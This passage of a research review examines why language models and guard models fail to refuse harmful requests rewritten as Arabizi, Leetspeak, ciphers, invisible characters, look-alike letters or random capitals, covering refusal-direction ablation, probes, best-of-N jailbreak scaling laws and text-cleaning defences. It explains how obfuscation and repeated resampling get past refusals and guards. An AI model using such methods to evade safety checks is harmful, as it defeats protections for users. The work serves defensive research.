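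Qwen3-4B identified 78.5% of Arabizi requests when it chose from options in Arabic script. It refused 6% of the requests without decoding them and none after decoding them itself. It could usually pick the meaning from a list, but apparently couldn't write it down accurately enough to recognize the harm.

The success with ITRANS is good evidence that the models can extract the meaning, and a developer could use the method without retraining a model. But we can't infer much from this success about what happened inside a model when it first received the rewritten text, because any model that can transliterate well ends up with an ordinary request, which it would refuse.

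Models have internal links between scripts that a decoding instruction could draw on. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts and in Latin letters. The two versions became easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers. When models converted words from one non-Latin script to another, pieces of the word in Latin letters often appeared in intermediate layers before the final script did. But the researchers averaged the internal vectors over whole sentences, so the early similarity doesn't prove that a model understood both versions equally well.

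### Do the remaining refusals use the usual mechanism?

Models still refused some rewritten requests. To test whether these refusals have the same internal cause as ordinary ones, Bin Safi calculated the refusal direction from requests in ordinary script and removed it while the models processed the refused requests again. The last column shows how many of these requests the models then complied with. Removing a random direction never made a model comply.

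| Model | Rewriting | Engagement | Refusals tested | Turned into compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Bin Safi sees two cases. When a model reads a rewritten request poorly, the usual refusal mechanism produces the few refusals that occur, but most requests don't trigger it. Better reading should therefore restore refusals. When a model reads the rewriting well, refusals depend on something that the usual refusal direction doesn't capture, and safety training on more scripts would be the better remedy.

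Bin Safi places all three Arabizi results in the poor-reading regime, but Gemma-3-27B engaged with 88% of Arabizi requests, as much as Llama-3.2-3B did with Leetspeak. The five results fit a gradual decline about as well as they fit two regimes. They could also reflect a difference between Arabizi and Leetspeak unrelated to how well the models read them.

The Leetspeak results are also hard to interpret because removing the English direction doesn't work reliably even on ordinary English. In Llama-3.2-3B, it eliminated only 22–30% of English refusals. For Gemma-2-9B, the appendix gives two very different figures for English. When a judge model decided whether the response complied, removing the direction eliminated 26% of refusals in ordinary English, about the same as in Leetspeak. A word-based count at a neighbouring layer gave 93.5% for English and 25.5% for Leetspeak. Only the word-based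 count supports the idea that Gemma refuses Leetspeak through a different mechanism.

If there is such a route, it may partly be a reaction to the odd spelling. Llama-3.2-3B refused 74% of the Leetspeak requests in the decoding experiment, but only 42% after converting them to normal English. Its conversions were poor, which may explain the whole drop. But the refusal rate would also be expected to drop if the digits themselves had made the model more likely to refuse.

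Bin Safi also tried activation patching, replacing a model's internal state at the end of a rewritten request with its state for the same request in ordinary script. This restored some refusals, but the state for an *unrelated* harmful request worked about as well, with a difference below 10 points in 27 of 30 combinations of model and rewriting. The state at that position therefore seems to lack a general signal to refuse rather than the details of the request.

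A comparison of sparse-autoencoder features also points more to a general difficulty with reading than to a special weakness in refusal. An ordinary request and its rewritten version shared 21% to 54% of their 100 most active features, compared with 59% to 77% for two paraphrases in the same script. The overlap fell as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones.

Training a model on requests in the ordinary script can still help it with transliterated ones. Zbib and colleagues trained their five models to refuse harmful requests in standard Arabic. The models then refused about 90–93% of those requests, and their refusal rates for harmful requests in Arabizi rose by 5 to 13 points. In four of the five, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless Arabizi requests also grew, so those four hadn't just become more cautious. But no model refused as many as 90% of the harmful Arabizi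 requests, and three still refused fewer than 55%.

### When the harm is represented but the model doesn't refuse

A translated word is a different word, not a surface variant, but translation raises the same question about refusals. For translated requests, the evidence points more towards the model having the meaning but not using it.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text on the web, and 43.9% in the six with the least, which include Swahili and Khmer. They refused about 10% of harmless requests in those six languages.

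The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten best-resourced languages and scored each request by how far the model's state extends along it. In most of the 23 languages, this score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the others. AUROC only compares requests within one language, so it doesn't reflect this shift. For example, a model that refuses when the score is above 6 would refuse correctly in a language where harmful requests score around 10 and harmless ones around 2. In a language where the scores are around 5 and 1, the requests are just as easy to separate, but the model would refuse none of them.

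Interventions support this explanation. Removing the direction in the middle layers stopped most refusals in the high-resource languages. Adding it restored many refusals in the low-resource languages, though this took a larger amount. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to add or remove the direction, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. On average, this widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 34.0 to 54.5 percentage points.

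Adding the direction didn't always make the model refuse. With Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic, the classifier correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but the model failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even though the direction had been added. The model may have lacked something besides a strong enough signal. Aziz and colleagues sorted responses only into refusals and non-refusals, so some of their "action failures" could be off-topic text like that in Bin Safi's experiments. But at least some are not, since *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a fluent Swahili answer in which a Mistral model clearly understood a harmful request and complied.

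The high AUROC may also overstate how well the models represent harm. The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and style. A model could often tell them apart by recognizing just one alarming word.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a harder comparison, pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and about the same length, then translating both into 17 other languages. Probes for harmfulness reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the group of languages with the least training text. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' performance fell towards chance in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues, whose study included two of the same three models, had detected harmfulness in Yoruba well above chance. They measured it in earlier layers,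 which may explain part of the disagreement, but some of their success could have come from differences in topic between the harmful and harmless requests.

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusals fail in two ways. In many languages, the model represents the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak. In the languages with the least training text, the harm signal breaks down. They place romanized text in the second group, which would agree with Bin Safi's results. However, their main probe results cover only ordinary translations, and they didn't use activation patching to test for causes.

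Their results on responses to transliterated text are also hard to use. Non-refusals were very common when they romanized languages such as Korean and Arabic, but almost absent for some languages that already use Latin letters. They conclude that the script matters more than the amount of training text. But they counted every coherent non-refusal as a success, and they checked coherence by a response's language, valid characters and length, not its topic. One result also looks like a data error, because Qwen2.5-7B's rate of non-refusals for Yoruba fell from 75% to 0% after romanization, which should do little more than remove accents from a language already written in Latin letters.

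### Would stronger models read the request and answer it?

Bin Safi warns that stronger models may understand rewritten requests well enough to give harmful answers. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the study, had the highest rate of specific harmful content in Arabizi, at 4.0%. But it refused 74% of Arabizi requests, more than any other model, and answered about 16% of the requests it engaged with, compared with 45% for Llama-3.1-8B. Better comprehension therefore came with more harmful answers in total, but not with a weaker tendency to refuse requests the model understood.

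Frontier models read altered text well. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable models keep most of their abilities when working with encoded text.

The best comparison of weaker and stronger models comes from translated requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models that could fetch a web page before answering. They checked comprehension separately by asking the models to summarize in English the goal of each request. When the requests were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 10.0–48.4% of the goals, compared with 99.2% when the requests were in English. The larger open models and the closed ones identified 60.1–94.7%.

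The table shows how often a model's answer was harmful after it had fetched the page.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Closed (Claude, Gemini and GPT models from 2025) | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, found that small models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in English because they often misunderstood the task. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the harm rate stayed about level between English and the low-resource languages when the models understood the request (67.9% and 71.0%), but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% when they didn't. The researchers call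 this pattern "safety-by-failure" and contrast it with Qwen3-VL, which actively refuses in many languages.

The closed models became more harmful outside English, most of all in Chinese and Hindi, which they handle well, so misreading can't explain the increase. These rates are much higher than Bin Safi's partly because the fetched English page already contained the harmful information, which a model could repeat without fully understanding the request. The experiment also changed the language rather than the spelling, so it supports Bin Safi's warning only indirectly.

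Models can give more harmful answers even when they understand requests less well. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that process spoken requests. When the speech mixed two languages, the models complied with fewer harmless requests (55.7%, down from 70.9%) and gave more off-topic or confused responses, but harmful answers increased from 16.4% to 20.9%. If poor comprehension were the only effect, harmful answers should have become rarer.

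But a model can get better at understanding requests without getting worse at refusing harmful ones. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that three open models never refused a request in Yoruba, although they refused many in English. When they gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, it was often because they understood the requests poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood requests well in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them.

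## Capitals, spacing and invisible characters in refused requests

In Bin Safi's experiments, models mostly responded to rewritten requests with off-topic text, so they probably hadn't understood them. Random capitals, extra spaces and invisible characters change the text less. People can still read it, and models often can too, so if a model fails to refuse such a request, the reason may be something other than not understanding it.

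The most careful study of this question, *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open content guards, which are separate models that classify a prompt as safe or unsafe. It ran Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion) on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones about the same topics, each in 19 altered forms. Twelve forms were ciphers and codes, two reversed the order of the words or letters, and five changed or added characters, for example by inserting invisible characters or swapping letters for look-alikes. None changed only capitals or ordinary spaces, so the study provides only indirect evidence about those.

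### Looking inside a guard

Like a chat model that fails to refuse, a guard model that labels an altered harmful prompt "safe" may have failed to recover the prompt's meaning, or may have recovered it and still given the wrong label. More training on safety labels could fix the second problem but probably not the first.

To tell the two apart, the researchers trained a linear probe on each guard's residual stream to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text. They then applied it to the altered prompts without retraining it. A probe trained on altered prompts could have picked up any difference between the two sets. One trained only on plain text should work on a cipher only if the guard has turned the cipher into something like its plain-text state. To get the guard's verdict, they compared its scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens in the same run. Together, the two readings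 give four outcomes:

| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harm | Blocked because of its content | Readable but not acted on |
| Probe finds no harm | Blocked without being read | Never read |

If the researchers couldn't show that the probe worked for a kind of change, they recorded the result as "unmeasured" rather than "never read", so that a limit of the probe wouldn't be mistaken for a failure of the guard.

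### How the controls shrank the result

Most of the study's work went into checking whether the probe was detecting meaning. The table shows the number of kinds of change, out of 19, for which the probe passed each successive test.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Beats labels shuffled among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Beats its own score on text that the guard's base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
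| Works on prompts that were not in its training set | 3 | 4 |

For the first test, the researchers shuffled the labels "harmful" and "harmless" 200 times to see how well the probe could score by chance. They had tried the probe at 64 places in each guard (two token positions in each of 32 layers) and used the best one, so to keep the comparison fair, they also took the best of the 64 scores after each shuffle.

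Length explains why so many results disappeared in the second test. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and sorting prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. Every cipher preserves this difference, so a probe can seem to detect harm in enciphered text when it is only detecting length. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length preserves the link between label and length, so the shuffled version has the same advantage.

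For the third test, the researchers asked the general-purpose models that the guards were built from to decode each kind of text. Llama failed every time on 12 kinds, and Mistral on 14. The guards probably can't decode those kinds either, so the probe's scores on them show how well it does when there is no meaning to find. To pass, a score had to exceed the average of those scores by two standard deviations. The most striking early result did not pass. On a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, the probe had seemed to find harm in 77 of the 100 harmful prompts, while Llama Guard blocked none.

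The last test checked whether the probe might be recognizing particular prompts instead of detecting harm in general, since it had trained on the plain versions of the same prompts. When the researchers trained it on half of the prompts and tested it on altered versions of the other half, its highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The researchers also needed a control for the verdicts, because each altered prompt came with a sentence naming the encoding, and a guard might react to that sentence. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts when accents and similar marks were added to the letters. But it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless prompts that had the sentence and no marks, so the researchers excluded the result for added marks. That left three kinds of change for each guard: invisible characters, look-alike letters and reversed word order. Reversed word order served as a comparison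 because it leaves every word intact.

### What survived

The table shows the results for the two character changes, per 100 harmful prompts. The last column gives the spread across 200 ways of splitting the prompts in half.

| Guard | Change | Blocked | Readable but not acted on | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Invisible characters | 83 | 8.1 | 2–16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Look-alike letters | 92 | 3.3 | 0–8 |
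| WildGuard | Invisible characters | 71 | 6.8 | 2–14 |
| WildGuard | Look-alike letters | 75 | 4.1 | 0–10 |

The two guards blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful prompts when they were written in plain text. The researchers conclude that, with invisible characters, both guards sometimes represent the harmful content but still return "safe", in about 8 and 7 of 100 prompts. These figures were 17 and 23 before the memory test. For look-alike letters, the spread includes zero.

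Even the smaller figures may be too high. The probe counted a prompt as readable if it scored above 75% of the harmless prompts with the same change, so a quarter of harmless prompts also count as readable. Llama Guard let through 17 harmful prompts with invisible characters, and WildGuard let through 29. If the guards had recovered nothing harmful from any of these, the probe would still have counted about 4 of Llama Guard's and 7 of WildGuard's as readable. The WildGuard result is no higher than false alarms alone would produce. The Llama Guard result is about twice what false alarms would produce, but its spread includes 4. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because the retrained probe misses some readable prompts, but that reason doesn't account for false alarms.

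The evidence that the guards can usually read such text is stronger. With invisible characters, the probe's AUROC was about 0.77 for both guards, above the thresholds of 0.71 and 0.66 from the third test, and both guards still blocked most of the harmful prompts. With ciphers, they blocked at most 2 in 100. The guards probably couldn't read the ciphers, since the underlying models couldn't decode most of them. But a linear probe can miss information, so the researchers are right to leave those results as unmeasured.

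Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts written in full-width letters (the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting), while WildGuard blocked none. The probe failed at least one test for each guard on these letters, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

The study didn't remove the harm signal to see whether the verdicts changed, so it can't show that the guards use the signal the probe finds. It also doesn't cover chat models, which have to write an answer as well as judge the request.

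### A rare lapse over many attempts

Random capitals and spacing have a rival explanation that doesn't involve failed merging. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always refuses a request may occasionally answer it. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of such a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose that $p$, the chance that a model answers a request it normally refuses, is 0.5% per attempt. The chance of at least one answer is then 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000. Someone who tries a new pattern of capitals each time may credit the last pattern with a success that repeating the original request would probably have produced too.

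A model sometimes answers a harmful request that it usually refuses, even when the text is unchanged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B. None of their three ways of judging answers found a success in the basic test. When the model answered each request 100 times, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A 0.7% chance of a harmful answer per attempt would be enough to produce this result.

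A simple check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because it accepted incoherent or unrelated text. Nguyen and colleagues point out that picking from many responses also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 200 has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

A success rate over many attempts measures something different from a success rate for one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens comparing the two to comparing two-year survival in treated patients with three-year survival in untreated ones. If researchers try hundreds of re-cased versions of a request but only one ordinary version, the re-cased versions will seem to get past refusals more often even if capitals have no effect.

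Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that repeatedly making random changes to a request lowers refusal more than repeating it unchanged, so chance is not the whole explanation. They found no clear pattern to which changes succeed. Splitting an unchanged text into different tokens can also lower refusal.

But a change may have only a small effect on a single attempt. If random capitals raised $p$, the chance of a lapse per attempt, from 0.2% to 0.6%, the chance of at least one lapse in 100 attempts would rise from 18% to 45%. So random capitals can have a large effect over many attempts even if the model recognizes re-cased words nearly as well as ordinary ones.

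### Why the curve depends on the mix of requests

Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and this changes the shape of the curve. The table shows the average chance of at least one lapse for two invented sets of requests with the same average $p$. In one set, every request has a $p$ of 5.05%, while in the other, half have a $p$ of 10% and half have a $p$ of 0.1%.

| Attempts | All requests alike | Half easy, half hard |
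|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

In the mixed set, the model soon lapses on the easy requests but takes longer to lapse on the hard ones, so the average rises quickly at first and then slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with data from several models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For each request, the chance of no lapse fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests followed a power law for most models, because a few requests had a very small $p$.

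In a power law, the share of requests $F$ that the model has never answered after $N$ attempts is roughly

$$F(N) \approx C\,N^{-b}$$

for some constants $C$ and $b$. If $b$ is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for large $N$ this pattern requires a particular distribution of $p$ near zero, with a density proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law because it eventually gave in on every request, so its data had no group of extremely hard ones.

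### The dispute over the power law

Hughes and colleagues reported the power law in 2024, and researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether it is real. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues assumed that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This assumption leads to an exact power law for large $N$. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

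Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that $F$ followed a power law for unaltered requests but a faster, exponential decline when a strong attack was used on a weaker model. In their account, such an attack gives even the safest request a minimum chance of failure on every attempt.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In Biroli's statistical model, the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely small values are rarer than in a Beta distribution and the exponent $b$ grows slowly with the number of attempts. In one experiment, $b$ rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli also used data from up to 100 altered versions of each request to predict the results for 10,000 versions in two language models. The predicted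 share of unanswered requests was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the method of Feng and colleagues.

Biroli also suggests that the exponential decline comes from small test sets. Once a model has complied with every request but the hardest, the curve depends on that single request, and the curve for any single request is exponential. When Biroli used random subsets of the requests, the exponential part began earlier in smaller subsets, as this explanation predicts. The explanation fits Biroli's data well, but it may not account for the results of Halder and colleagues, who used optimized attacks instead of random changes.

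The labels are another weakness. A human check found that only 14% of the answers from one model that Biroli's main judge had flagged as harmful actually were. With a stricter judge, the drifting exponent still predicted the results better than the alternatives.

The dispute matters for forecasting how often a model will fail under sustained pressure. It has little bearing on merging, because all of these curves describe how $p$ varies between requests but don't explain why a particular request has its value of $p$.

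### Do some altered versions work better than others?

Biroli found that $p$ differs between altered versions of the same request, so lapses are not pure luck. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe on the vector at the end of the altered request predicted how likely that version was to get an unsafe answer. On new data, the probe explained 69% of the variation in that likelihood between versions of the same request. Changing the model's state along the probe's direction also changed how often the model complied.

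This combines the two explanations, since each version has its own chance $p_i$ and many attempts make even small chances add up:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

Failed merging could be one of the reasons why some versions have a higher $p_i$.

The probe result doesn't show that it is. In all five models, the probe explained nothing at the embedding layer and worked best 80–95% of the way through the layers, long after the early layers that assemble split words. A difference in merging could still start early and become readable only later. Most of Biroli's experiments also added random noise to the embeddings and left the tokens unchanged. The same statistical model fitted random changes to characters too, but the probe's success with noise may not carry over to capitals or spaces.

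### Cleaning the text before a guard reads it

A program can undo some changes before a guard or model receives the text. It can delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes using a table, and apply one of the standard conversions in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025). One of these, NFKC, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, for example. It leaves plain English letters and spaces unchanged, so it can't undo unusual capitals or ordinary extra spaces. Look-alikes need a separate table because NFKC treats a Cyrillic "а" as a different letter from the English "a".

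The best evidence on cleaning comes from programs that detect AI-written text, which have the same problem. *NormDetect* (2026) reports that documents with invisible characters averaged 506 tokens before cleaning and 279 after. These characters reduced the share of AI-written documents that a detector caught from 75.5% to 2.0%, and cleaning raised it to 62.0%. Look-alike letters reduced the share to 4.2%, and cleaning raised it to 56.3%. Cleaning should help guards similarly, since it removes the unusual tokens.

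A longer list of replacements isn't always better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Unicode's full list of look-alikes undid 98.0% of the substitutions but raised false accusations on unaltered human text for four of nine detectors. A table of 47 look-alike pairs undid 61.8% and caused no additional false accusations. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that cleaning the text a detector checks helps, but cleaning its training text removes the altered examples it could have learned from.

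Cleaning can also destroy meaning. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to changing capitals into small letters. Some languages need invisible characters. The Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names" without it. In Sinhala, deleting one such character garbles the name of Sri Lanka. Look-alike tables can also alter web addresses, code and names that legitimately contain the listed characters.

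Developers can limit the damage by cleaning only a copy of the text. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that prepares scanned books for computer use, applies its most destructive cleaning to an internal version used only to find duplicate passages. A developer could likewise give the cleaned copy to the guard and the original to the chat model, though the guard would then sometimes judge a slightly different text from the one the model answers.

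Changes to capitals and spacing are harder to undo. Lowercasing everything is easy, but it turns "US" into "us". Rejoining spaced-out letters requires guesswork, since "n o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here".

Ciphers and respellings have to be decoded. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guard that decodes prompts before classifying them. The guard stopped 94% of prompts across ten kinds of attack, 36 to 65 percentage points more than existing guards. That figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the guard would block. As in Bin Safi's experiments, the benefit depends on how accurate the decoding is and doesn't explain why the original guards failed.

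### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured both canonicity and refusal on the same requests with altered capitals. Busigin and Pinter measured canonicity on lower-case words but used no requests, and Dillitzer and colleagues measured the effects of capitals on ordinary questions. Studies of random capitals in harmful requests have counted refusals without checking whether the model recognized the words. Biroli's probe comes closest, but it predicts unsafe answers directly and doesn't test whether any word was merged.

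The experiment would take a set of harmful requests, write each in many patterns of capitals, and estimate $p$ for every version by collecting many answers. This takes a lot of answers, since a version with a $p$ of 1% yields only about 10 lapses in 1,000 attempts, give or take 3. For each version, researchers would also compare the model's internal vectors for the important words with those for the same words in ordinary casing. They could then fit

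$$\log\frac{p_{r,i}}{1-p_{r,i}} = \gamma_r + \beta\, c_{r,i} + \lambda\, n_{r,i}$$

where $r$ is the request, $i$ is the pattern of capitals, $c$ is the average similarity for the important words, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The term $\gamma_r$ allows for the fact that some requests are easier than others. If failed merging causes the lapses, $\beta$ should be clearly negative, because refusals would fail more often when the words are less similar to their usual forms. If the lapses have nothing to do with merging, $\beta$ should be close to zero.

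A perfect match isn't the goal for capitals, so only differences between versions of the same request would be informative. The researchers would also need to test harmless requests with the same patterns and check that the answers are on topic. A negative $\beta$ would still show only a correlation. To test for a cause, they could use activation patching to replace the vectors of badly merged words with those of the same words in ordinary casing, and see whether the refusals return.
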